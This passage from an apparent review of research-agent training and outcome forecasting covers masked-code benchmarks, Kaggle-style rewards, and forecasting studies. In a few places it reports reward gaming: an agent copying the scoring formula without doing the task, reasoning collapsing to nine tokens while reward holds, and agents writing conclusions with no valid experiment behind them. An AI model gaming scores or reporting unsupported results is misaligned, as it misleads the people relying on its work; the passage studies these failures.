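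When one function was missing, the paper barely helped GPT-4o because the surrounding code often showed what the function had to do. The model passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. When four functions were missing, it passed none without the paper. A benchmark that removes one function at a time may therefore be testing how well a model completes code, even though the code comes from research.

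The models in these studies are well over a year old. Scores on CORE-Bench's hardest level rose from about a third to near the maximum within a year, so current agents would probably do far better on masked code too.

These tasks suit training because attempts are inexpensive and have mixed results. An attempt with GPT-4o took about 13 minutes and cost $0.59, so a group of 64 would cost about $38. Judging alone would cost more than $4,200 for 64 PaperBench attempts. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks on a single try and 48.2% at least once in five tries, so it both passed and failed some of the same tasks. GRPO needs this mix of successes and failures, and a trainer could maintain it by starting with one missing function and removing more as the model improves.

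### Tasks scored by a measured result

Masked-code tasks require the agent to reproduce the behaviour of existing code, but MLE-bench lets it use any method. The tasks in MLE-bench are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent receives the data and a metric, and a grader scores its predictions on examples whose answers the agent hasn't seen.

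In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight of these tasks to study forecasting. They give the example of a simple text classifier with a log loss of 0.432. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed training a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions, which reduced the loss to 0.361. Because the improvement could be measured, nobody had to decide whether this was the right solution.

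On tasks like these, the leading models may no longer differ much in coding skill. When Bansal and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas, 58 scored nearly the same with either model.

Other benchmarks use research problems instead of Kaggle competitions. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven research tasks, which Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider too few in *EXP-Bench*. Falck and colleagues list PostTrainBench and AIRS-Bench, both from 2026, as benchmarks that give agents a research score to improve. They also describe how Goldie and colleagues generate a very large number of tasks by combining a modest set of hand-designed components.

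### Training a small model on Kaggle tasks

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used scores like these as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with about three billion parameters, separately on each of 12 MLE-bench tasks. They chose tasks for which the model could already produce a correctly formatted submission. They trained it with proximal policy optimization, the predecessor of GRPO.

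At each step the model wrote a plan and a program, and the program's result determined the reward:

| What the program did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Failed immediately | −10 |
| Failed after some progress | −10, plus 0.1 for each milestone reached |
| Produced valid predictions | The task's own score, usually between −1 and 1 |

The seven milestones included loading the data and training a model. To detect them, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-3B inserted print statements into the program, such as "loaded data" after the data has loaded. If the program crashed, the printed lines showed how far it had got. A program that reached five milestones would get −9.5, slightly more than one that failed at once but far less than one that worked. The model therefore gains little by reaching milestones without producing a working program. Using a frozen copy also prevents the model in training from learning to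 print the lines without doing the work.

Partial credit improved the best solutions by an average of 22%. Without it, more training runs failed to find any valid solution, so they had no success to learn from.

Yang and colleagues compared the small trained model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used AIDE, a scaffold that searches through many solutions and saves the best. The trained model was better by an average of 22%. It did better on eight of the 12 tasks and worse on three, and Claude's agent made no valid submission on the remaining one. In a task on identifying plant species from their leaves, training reduced the model's log loss to 0.124, while Claude's was 0.436. In a task on matching phrases from patents, where higher scores are better, the trained model scored 0.527 and Claude scored 0.805.

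The comparison favours the trained model in some respects. Yang and colleagues graded 128 of its attempts at each task and reported the best one, whereas AIDE has to choose a solution before it is graded. The same grader supplied both the reward during training and the final score. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs for each task, and the Claude results date from 2024.

The experiment shows that training on a measured score can make a small model much better at a particular problem. Yang and colleagues tested each model only on the task it had trained on, so the results don't establish that the model became better at machine learning in general.

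### How slow experiments distort training

A mathematics checker takes about the same time for every answer, but machine learning programs can take from a second to several days to run. Waiting for the slowest program before each update would leave most machines idle. Trainers therefore often update the model as results arrive, which favours programs that finish quickly.

Suppose the machines spend an hour on a program that takes one minute and another hour on a program that takes ten. They will return 60 fast results and six slow ones. If the slow program is twice as good, with an advantage of 1 compared with 0.5, the total push towards each is:

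**fast: 60 × 0.5 = 30**

**slow: 6 × 1 = 6**

Training would push the model five times as hard towards the worse program. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each result's contribution by its running time:

**fast: 60 × 0.5 × 1 minute = 30**

**slow: 6 × 1 × 10 minutes = 60**

The slow program now gets twice the push, in line with its advantage. (In practice they also divide by the average running time, to keep the updates from becoming too large.)

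This calculation assumes the two programs get equal machine time. If each machine instead finished one program before choosing the next at random, it would run both equally often in the long run, and the correction would favour slow programs too much. The bias would then come mainly from time limits that stop slow programs and from fast results arriving first.

The distortion appeared in practice. On a task of predicting which online requests for free pizza will succeed, the model with ordinary training settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, took longer and scored 0.65. With the correction, the model found a slower method that scored 0.67. Across the tasks, the correction improved the best solutions by about 4%, much less than partial credit did.

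The problem is likely to be worse for research than for Kaggle tasks, because informative experiments are often slow. A trainer can limit the time for each attempt, as Kim and colleagues did (to 30 minutes), but the agent then practises only on questions that a short experiment can answer. If an optimiser helps only late in a long training run, for example, short tests would show no benefit, and the agent would have reason to abandon it.

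### Whether the parts add up

Training on subtasks assumes that an agent that learns the parts of research can do the whole. This could fail because errors compound. If a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it completes only 35% of projects without an error. At 99% per step, it completes 90%. A modest improvement on each step can therefore greatly increase the share of projects completed, so a low score on complete projects may rise quickly.

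EXP-Bench measures both. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers, and each gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and code from which the relevant scripts are missing. The agent has to design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language-model judge grades the design, code and conclusion, and a program checks whether the code runs. The best agent in 2025, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, had these results:

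| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% |
| Implementation | 20.3% |
| Code runs | 15.0% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all fully correct | 1.4% |
| All of these, and the code runs | 0.5% |

Some of the fall from about 20% to 0.5% comes from removing partial credit, and would have happened even if combining the parts were easy. The design and implementation scores are the average share of requirements met, so an agent could score 20% by meeting a fifth of each task's requirements without completing any task. The last two rows give credit only for perfect work.

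Agents could earn points for one part without doing the others. Kon and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote a plausible conclusion with no valid experiment behind it, and that incorrect code often ran without errors. A conclusion is worth little without an experiment that supports it, and grading each part separately doesn't check for that support. Training a model on the parts separately would likewise do little to teach it to base its conclusions on its experiments.

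Multiplying success rates on the parts can also underestimate how often an agent completes the whole task, because the agent can notice an error and fix it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 69% of agents' first attempts crashed, but many recovered after debugging. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks when it could choose its next action, and 8.3% when it had to follow a fixed series of steps. Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter as much as accuracy on each part, and an agent can only practise it on tasks long enough for mistakes to occur.

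An agent that can do only parts of a research project is still useful to someone who can do the rest. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study in which people reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. Working with an agent roughly halved the time they needed. All the attempts with an agent finished, while a fifth of those without one ran out of time after three hours.

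### Who makes the research decisions

A more basic objection to subtasks is that most of the research decisions have been made before anyone cuts the subtask out of a project. In the image-classifier task, the paper's authors chose the question, the loss functions to compare, the images and the measure of success. Kim and colleagues then chose which function to remove and gave the agent the command to run, so the agent only had to turn a formula into code.

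Tasks with a measured score leave the method open but fix the goal. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to find the words that conveyed a tweet's sentiment. In one run, it settled on a program that copied the scoring formula and used it to search each tweet for a phrase, without any machine learning. A researcher might have realised that this defeated the task's purpose, but the score did not require the agent to consider that purpose.

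Falck and colleagues criticise training on scores more broadly. They argue that what agents discover while improving a fixed score tends not to generalise, and that the people who took the steps towards great inventions almost never had those inventions in mind. If they are right, an agent that always works towards a given score will miss much of what makes research valuable. The claim about great inventions is hard to test, but Yang and colleagues trained a separate model for every task, which is consistent with the claim about generalisation.

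The main reply is that a wide enough range of tasks could teach general skills. An agent that trains on thousands of different problems can't rely on a trick that works for only one, so it should learn habits that help with most of them, such as checking its data and trying cheap experiments first. Goldie and colleagues follow this idea in generating their tasks, and they keep some tasks out of training to test whether the skills carry over. Falck and colleagues accept part of this argument, citing earlier work outside language models in which agents trained on a vast and varied set of tasks adapted to new ones. However, they expect the same problems to return eventually in the task generator.

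The reply is more convincing for debugging, managing time and choosing among methods than for choosing a research question. The first three skills come up in almost every task, so practice on many tasks could plausibly improve them, but no generated task involves choosing a question. To find out how far the general skills extend, someone would have to train an agent on generated tasks and then give it a research problem with no score to improve.

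## Forecasts of results already published

Forecasting tasks isolate the choice of which idea to test. Agents get little practice at this choice from tasks that use masked functions or fixed scores. A model reads descriptions of two ideas and predicts which will perform better, and a program compares its answer with a published result. The labels take little work to produce because other researchers have already run the experiments.

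Reviewers' first impressions of which ideas look promising can mislead, though they are also easy to collect. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers' scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more after execution than their scores for the experts' ideas, including on effectiveness. A reward based on the reviews from before execution would have overrated the model's ideas.

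### Turning papers into questions

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built what they describe as the first benchmark for this task. They made the questions as follows:

1. They collected conference papers that compare methods with the same aim, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training).
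2. From each paper they extracted a pair of ideas and the results of both on a set of benchmarks. The summaries shown to the forecaster leave out the results.
3. They labelled the idea that won on most of the benchmarks as the better one.
4. People checked the test pairs and rewrote or removed the faulty ones. The most common fault was a metric read the wrong way round, such as treating a high perplexity as good. The checkers also removed pairs in which one idea had an unfair set-up because the paper used it only as a floor or ceiling.
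5. They split the pairs by date. The 1,585 test pairs come from papers published after the training data of their base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended. Another 6,000 pairs were for training.

The label would favour the invented optimiser if it beat its rival on two datasets and lost on a third, even if it lost by much more than it won by on the other two.

In the forecasting system, an agent retrieves earlier papers related to the two ideas, and then a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs predicts which idea did better. If the search included later papers, one of them could report the answer.

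### Scores for the system and for experts

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the full test set from about 51% to 77.0%. The set has 1,585 pairs, so the margin of error on the 77.0% is about two points. Wen and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoner than GPT-4.1, did no better than guessing, even with the same retrieved papers. Training GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning did not help, so the improvement seems to come from seeing many outcomes.

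The researchers also recruited 25 human experts and compared their majority votes with the system's answers on 45 pairs about language processing (NLP). The experts were right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues call this a large margin, but 45 pairs is a small sample. A rough 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n pairs is:

**p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)**

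This gives about 50% to 78% for the system and 34% to 63% for the experts, or roughly 14 points either way for each.

The overlap doesn't settle the matter, because both sides answered the same questions. A better test uses only the pairs that one side got right and the other got wrong. The system must have got seven more of these right than the experts did. If the split was eight to one, chance would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time; if it was 14 to seven, about 19%. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that the system forecasts better than the experts. It is weaker evidence about how well researchers judge their own projects, because they know far more about those than a summary contains.

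A smaller experiment used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and half from NLP experts. None had appeared online, so the system could not have read the answers. Researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each idea and compared it with a baseline method. Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 80%, so the true accuracy could be as high as on published work or no better than chance.

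### The two-order rule

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, found an extreme case in DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proofs. It chose correctly 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second. The model mostly picked the first proof, which gave it an average of about 52%, close to what random guessing would score.

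To guard against this, Wen and colleagues show the model each pair in both orders and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the better idea both times. This changes the score that a guesser would get:

| How the model answers | Average over single orders | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a new coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Picks an idea at random and sticks with it | 50% | 50% |
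| Always picks the first idea | 50% | 0% |

The claim that untrained models are at chance therefore depends on which kind of guesser they resemble. GPT-4.1's 51% before fine-tuning is about what a guesser would score if it always gave the same answer in both orders, but twice what independent coin flips would score. GPT-4.1 was at chance if it gave the same answer in both orders on every pair, but if it did so on only 80% of pairs, it was right on about 64% of those (51/80), which would be better than chance. A low score under this rule can mean that a model has no ability to compare the ideas, or that it has some ability but answers inconsistently.

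Models may give inconsistent answers most often when the ideas barely differ. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had language models compare school texts and student essays, and found that the order of presentation affected their answers mostly on close pairs. If the same is true of research ideas, most of the marks a model loses under the rule are on questions where either answer is nearly right. A person who sees each pair once has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so the rule, if anything, made the comparison with experts harder for the system.

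### Forecasts from leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took their pairs from leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They started from 1,918 NLP leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that has since closed. For each entry, they looked for the paper that introduced the method and had a language model summarise the idea without its results, names or dates. Human checkers found about 4% of the test summaries incomplete and 8% incorrect, and fixed or removed these.

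Each question names one benchmark. This avoids a weakness of majority labels, which can't be right for every benchmark when a method's ranking differs between them. For example, the audio model EAT leads on one collection of sounds but ranks much lower on another, where it scores 96% and the best method scores 99.1%.

Mule and colleagues kept pairs of methods whose scores on a leaderboard differed by about one, two or three of that leaderboard's standard deviations. If the standard deviation is five points, methods scoring 80 and 85 make a hard pair and methods scoring 80 and 90 a medium one, while 80 and 82 are too close to use. Excluding close pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the near-ties that researchers often face. The final dataset has 11,488 pairs, including 869 for testing.

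They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and used the same two-order rule as Wen and colleagues. A second test used 705 pairs with results from 2024 or later, taken from other fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules.

| Model | NLP leaderboards | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, answering directly | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
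| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |

GPT-5's 61.1% is well above chance by either standard, so a model can have some skill at this task without being trained on it. Before training, Qwen3-8B did worse than coin flips, most likely because it relied heavily on the order of the ideas. Some of its gain from training is therefore a gain in consistency, which alone would raise a random guesser's score from 25% to 50%. Mule and colleagues showed it every training pair in both orders, and afterwards the trained models gave consistent answers on more than 85% of test pairs.

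Scores in the other fields are harder to interpret because that test includes near-ties. GPT-5's score also fell, by 15 points, which suggests that the questions were harder overall. But the directly trained model's 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared, and the reasoning version led by only three points. Much of what Qwen3-8B learned in training seems to apply only to NLP leaderboards.

The main test also has a problem that Wen and colleagues avoided, which is that the model may already have read many of the papers. Mule and colleagues made sure that no idea appeared in both the training set and the test set, but they did not split the pairs by date, and Qwen3's developers have not published its training cut-off. Mule and colleagues reply that the model could hardly have memorised so many comparisons on specific benchmarks, and that its poor scores before they trained it are evidence against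 recall. Neither point is decisive, because a rough memory of which methods became popular would answer many questions, and training could teach the model to use that memory. On 52 pairs from papers dated 2025 or later, a trained model got 30 right, only five more than GPT-5. *Proof of Time* deals with the problem more directly, by limiting most models to evidence frozen in January 2025 and collecting the answers that November.

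Mule and colleagues also tested their models on pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. Their best model scored 67.5%, which they compare with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system had scored 77.0% on the published test set, but the two scores may not be strictly comparable, because Mule and colleagues count 1,750 pairs in the set they received.

The reasoning versions were meant to produce forecasts that people could inspect. Mule and colleagues trained them with variants of GRPO, using a reward of +3 for the right winner, −3 for the wrong one, and a small bonus for the right format. When they used reinforcement learning alone, the model eventually stopped reasoning. Its outputs shrank to nine tokens while its rewards recovered to their earlier level, because the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument. To prevent this, they first trained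 the model on a small set of explanations, including 170 from papers, of why one method had beaten another.

### The missing failures

Authors usually publish a new method because it beat the alternatives. A forecaster that can tell a paper's own method from a rival in the same paper can therefore usually pick the winner without judging either idea. Suppose the paper's own method wins 90% of published comparisons, but only 30% of the new ideas tried in a laboratory beat the existing method. Always choosing the new idea would score 90% on the published pairs and 30% in the laboratory.

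Leaderboards reduce this problem because their entries come from many papers, and each entry was probably some author's favourite. But they still leave out most of the ideas that failed. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), an analysis of design choices in language models, notes that particularly bad designs may never be trained or reported, so published data can't show how they perform. A forecaster trained on such data learns to tell good methods from better ones, but a laboratory with a hundred untested ideas mainly needs to know which will fail. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues more broadly that a literature with too few failed experiments "under-teaches falsification" to the models trained on it.

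Splitting the pairs by date doesn't correct for publication bias, because new papers are as selective as old ones. It is also unclear how much the bias affects forecasts. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a way to measure the effect in medicine, where registries record trials whether or not they succeed. If models make larger errors in the subfields whose published record is most skewed towards success, publication bias is a likely cause. Machine learning has no registry of similar scope.

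The 33 unpublished pairs come closest to a direct check for publication bias, because researchers wrote up the result of every idea they implemented. The system scored 13 points lower on these pairs than on published ones, as one would expect if that bias had helped it, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Each unpublished pair also compares a new idea with its baseline. If the baseline won 21 of the 33 comparisons, always choosing it would have matched the system's score, so 50% may be too low a standard for judging the system.

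Social scientists have a better archive to work with. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments, whose plans researchers had recorded in advance. This makes it harder to select only the successes. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the team calculated the effect from the difference between the simulated groups. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as pooled human forecasts did, and the correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. However, the predictions were systematically too large, an error that would not show up if GPT-4 had only been asked to pick winners. The method doesn't transfer easily to machine learning, because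 the experiments have no human participants for a language model to imitate.

### Clues in the descriptions

A forecaster may also pick up on features that correlate with winning but have little to do with whether an idea is sound, most obviously the idea's age. In Mule and colleagues' training pairs, the newer idea wins 57% of the time and the older one 18%, and the remaining pairs come from the same year. In the test pairs, always choosing the newer idea, with a fixed guess when the years match, would be right about 67% of the time, which is higher than GPT-5's score. The summaries contain no dates, but a description of an older type of network reveals its age. One of the reasoning models even justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent".

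The directly trained model had these scores:

| Test pairs | Share of test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer idea won | 55% | 84.9% |
| Older idea won | 21% | 69.7% |
| Ideas from the same year | 23% | 65.4% |

A model that relied only on age would get every pair in the second row wrong, so this model had also learned something else. The third row may best show how useful the model would be in practice, because a laboratory usually chooses between ideas that are all new. Accuracy there is 65.4%, well below the overall 77.1%, partly because same-year pairs are more often hard.

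Description length had little effect on this model's score, which was 78.5% when the winning idea had the longer description and 75.8% when it had the shorter one. One of the reasoning versions had a gap of nearly 13 points. Rewording the winning idea changed the trained models' scores by only a few points.

Wen and colleagues tested their system for sensitivity to recency, length and the names of laboratories, among other features, and concluded that it does not exploit superficial features. They then used a language model to look for clues they hadn't thought of. The model compared small groups of ideas that the system had preferred and rejected, and suggested 500 differences between the groups, such as the preferred ideas being more mathematical. For each suggested difference, the researchers divided the test pairs into those where it pointed to the winner and those where it did not. They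 discarded the suggestions that split the pairs too unevenly, which left 289.

On average, the system scored 81.3% when a clue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not. Wen and colleagues flagged the 34 of 289 clues for which the second score fell below 62%. Some of these suggested that the system preferred complex ideas and ideas specialised for one task. One might also expect a paper's own method to have these traits, unlike the simple baselines beside it.

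Passing these tests one at a time doesn't rule out a forecaster that relies entirely on clues. A system that followed the majority of 25 independent clues, each correct 60% of the time, would pick the winner in about 85% of pairs. On the pairs where any particular clue was wrong, the system would still be right about 79% of the time, because most of the other 24 clues would usually be correct. It would pass all 289 tests without understanding why any method works. Wen and colleagues accept that they cannot exclude some reliance on spurious features.

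Such clues are a problem only because they don't hold for every idea. An AI agent can describe a failed idea in as much technical detail as a successful one, and all of its ideas are new. To find out whether a forecaster still works on an agent's ideas, someone has to run the experiments, including the ones that fail, as Bansal and colleagues did for their Kaggle tasks.

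## Forecasts of newly run experiments

Researchers who run the experiments themselves get a result for every idea, including the failures that authors rarely publish. The results are also less likely to be in the forecasting model's training data. Because each result is a change from a known starting score, researchers can ask the model to predict the size of the change as well as whether the idea will help. The disadvantage is that every new answer requires an experiment.

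Running new experiments reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Two of the four studies below use Kaggle competitions, which people have discussed online for years. A model may have learned from those discussions which methods did well in a competition, even if its training data didn't include the particular program it is given.

### Predicting the size of a change

For each of their eight Kaggle tasks, Bansal and colleagues began with a program that would have ranked near the middle of the competition. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two more changes to each of the four new programs. That made 12 ideas per model on each task and 288 in total, of which the researchers could analyse 269.

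To collect enough failures, they asked the models half of the time for ideas that would worsen the score but that a competent researcher might still suggest in good faith. The models often misjudged their own ideas. Only 52% of the changes that Kimi K3 meant as improvements improved the score, and 27% of the changes it expected to do harm also improved it.

Five models then predicted the score after each change, given the current program and its score, the idea, and the changed lines of code. The tasks use different metrics, so Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the outcomes on that task. They fitted a line to the predicted and actual changes in score. R² is the share of the variation that this line accounts for, from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (every point on the line).

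| Model | R² | Slope of the line | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so a forecaster that always predicted a decline would get the direction right at most 57% of the time. All five models beat that by a clear margin. Their forecasts also showed no sign of bias towards their own ideas, which matters because a research agent would usually be forecasting the results of its own ideas.

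Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one of the dog-breed experiments, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier, expecting it to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

Opus 5.5 did much better on an idea for predicting which online requests for free pizza would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the giver's username is known. Opus predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, close to the actual 2.75, while Kimi K3 predicted a decline. The column presumably reveals the outcome, since only a successful request has a giver. Predicting the gain takes some understanding of the data, but a researcher would probably remove the column rather than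 report the result.

Each idea was run only once, so some of the variation that the models failed to predict is due to chance. Even a perfect forecaster would have an R² below 1, by an unknown amount.

### Whether the models underestimate large effects

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. Opus 5.5's slope is 0.61, so when the actual improvement is two standard deviations, the model predicts about 1.2 on average.

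This describes the forecasts correctly but doesn't show that they are too cautious. The largest actual changes tend to be partly due to luck, which a good forecast leaves out. If a forecaster always predicted the true average outcome given the information it had, the slope of this line would equal its R². For Opus that would be 0.49, and its actual slope is higher.

Someone choosing experiments sees the prediction and wants to know the outcome, so the more useful line runs the other way, from predictions to outcomes. Its slope is R² divided by the original slope:

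**0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80**

If Opus 5.5 predicts that one idea will beat another by two standard deviations, the actual difference will be about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The same calculation gives 0.62 for Kimi K3 and values in between for the other three models. By this measure, all five models exaggerate the differences between ideas, so an agent should shrink a predicted gain before comparing it with the cost of a run.

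### The value of the top-ranked idea

An agent with many ideas and little computing time only needs to identify the best few. Under a simple Gaussian model, where predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, R² determines how good the top-ranked idea will be.

Suppose an agent has ten ideas whose gains have a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best idea beats the average idea by 1.54 points. The highest of the ten predictions is likewise 1.54 standard deviations above the average prediction. But predictions and outcomes are only partly correlated. With a correlation of r, each standard deviation of prediction is worth r standard deviations of actual gain. For Opus 5.5, r is the square root of 0.49, or 0.7, so the top-ranked idea gains:

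**0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 points**

The factor of 1.54 appears in both figures and cancels, so the top-ranked idea yields a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain, regardless of the number of ideas. Bansal and colleagues report that this fraction is about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

Both gains are measured relative to the average idea, not the current program. If the average idea makes the program one point worse, the best of the ten improves it by 0.54 points and the top-ranked one by only 0.08, about 15% as much.

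The 70% may also be too high for an agent choosing among its own ideas. Half of the ideas in the dataset were supposed to make results worse, which widens the spread of outcomes and makes them easier to tell apart, whereas an agent's ideas would all be attempts at improvement. If the predictable part of the variation were half as large and the unpredictable part stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.49 to about 0.32 and the share from 70% to 57%.

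### Choosing between two programs

In a larger dataset, the task is only to predict which of two programs will score higher. For *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that two AI agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They paired programs for the same task and removed ambiguous pairs, which left 18,438 comparisons.

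The forecaster reads both programs and a report on the data. To make the report, GPT-5.1 writes a script that summarises the dataset, and a person checks that the script ran properly. GPT-5.1 then turns the output into advice, such as a warning that accuracy would be a misleading metric because only 8.5% of the examples are positive.

DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly on 61.5% of the pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program scored 50.8%. In a separate comparison of inputs, DeepSeek scored 56.7% from the code alone and 61.3% with the report. With a report on the wrong dataset it scored 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content and not just from a longer prompt.

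When Zheng and colleagues ran both programs and chose the one that scored better on data held back from training, they picked the winner on the hidden test only 72.2% of the time, so perfect accuracy isn't a sensible target for forecasts. DeepSeek's forecasts take seconds, and their accuracy is about halfway between chance and 72.2%.

On one task, predicting the type of forest cover from maps, both models were right less often than a coin flip would be (38.7% and 42.7% of 275 pairs). This suggests that their usual predictions about which methods work were wrong for that dataset. But the 275 pairs come from only 24 programs, so a few misjudged programs could account for much of the shortfall.

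### Why the scores are not directly comparable

These studies report three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the forecaster picks the better option. Spearman rank correlation compares the predicted and actual order of a list. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. R² depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

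They can disagree about which forecaster is better. Suppose three versions of the invented optimiser have actual gains of 0, 1 and 10 points:

| | Predicted gains | Pairs correct | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Forecaster B | 1, 0, 10 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Forecaster A ranks the versions correctly but fails to predict how much better the last one is. Forecaster B swaps two versions that barely differ but predicts the important one exactly. Both would choose the best version.

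Under the Gaussian model, the correlation r fixes all three measures. Pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and rank correlation is (6/π) × arcsin(r/2):

| R² | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 62% | 0.35 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.48 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 75% | 0.68 | 70% |
| 0.81 | 86% | 0.89 | 90% |

The same forecaster can have an R² of 0.13 and a pairwise accuracy of 62%, although the two scores sound quite different. Similarly, DeepSeek scored 61.3% on pairs but 31.1% when it had to find the best of five programs, where guessing would score 20%.

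Real outcomes don't follow the model closely enough to use the table for conversions. When the average change is zero, the formula for pairwise accuracy also gives the chance of predicting the right direction. The formula would give 75% for Opus 5.5, which actually predicted the right direction 82% of the time.

Forecasting accuracy also depends on the choice of questions. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested forecasters on 1,000 pairs of programs written by a research agent, after discarding pairs with nearly equal scores. GPT-5 was right on 64.7% of these pairs, compared with 59.0% on a similar set that kept the near-ties. The tests may have differed in other ways, but near-ties probably explain much of the gap.

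Foster and colleagues also define "better" differently from Zheng and colleagues, who compare only the programs' own scores. Foster and colleagues' agent keeps revising its programs, and the better program is the one that reached the highest score, either itself or through its descendants. This definition favors ideas that can be improved, but the agent spent more time on programs that scored well early, which gave them more chances to produce a high-scoring descendant. Wen and colleagues' system achieved 77.0% on published ideas, but that figure counts only pairs it got right in both orders, so it isn't comparable with either of the other results.

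### What past experiments add

The forecasters in Bansal and colleagues' study knew little about a task beyond the current program and its score. A laboratory usually has records of many earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such records help. (A research world model is their name for an outcome predictor, a model that forecasts an experiment's result before anyone runs it.)

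The dataset contains 2,653 records from nine research environments and took about 172,000 hours on H100 GPUs to gather. An environment is a fixed starting point that consists of a model, its data, a training or inference set-up, a computing budget and a way of scoring. Each record describes a change to that starting point and the resulting gain. Six environments involve training small language models from scratch, two involve training existing models further, and one involves making a finished model generate text faster.

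The forecaster was Claude Opus 5, and the records simply went into its prompt. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour predictor, which finds the most similar past changes and predicts the median of their gains. They tested forecasts on changes that did not appear in the records. The table gives rank correlations for records from the same environment:

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbours | Opus 5 with records |
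|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Faster text generation | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77, and they helped more than extra reasoning did. On OLMo3-100M, raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting brought it to 0.89. Of the 13 language models tested on OLMo3-100M, the weakest with records (0.64) narrowly beat the strongest without them (0.62).

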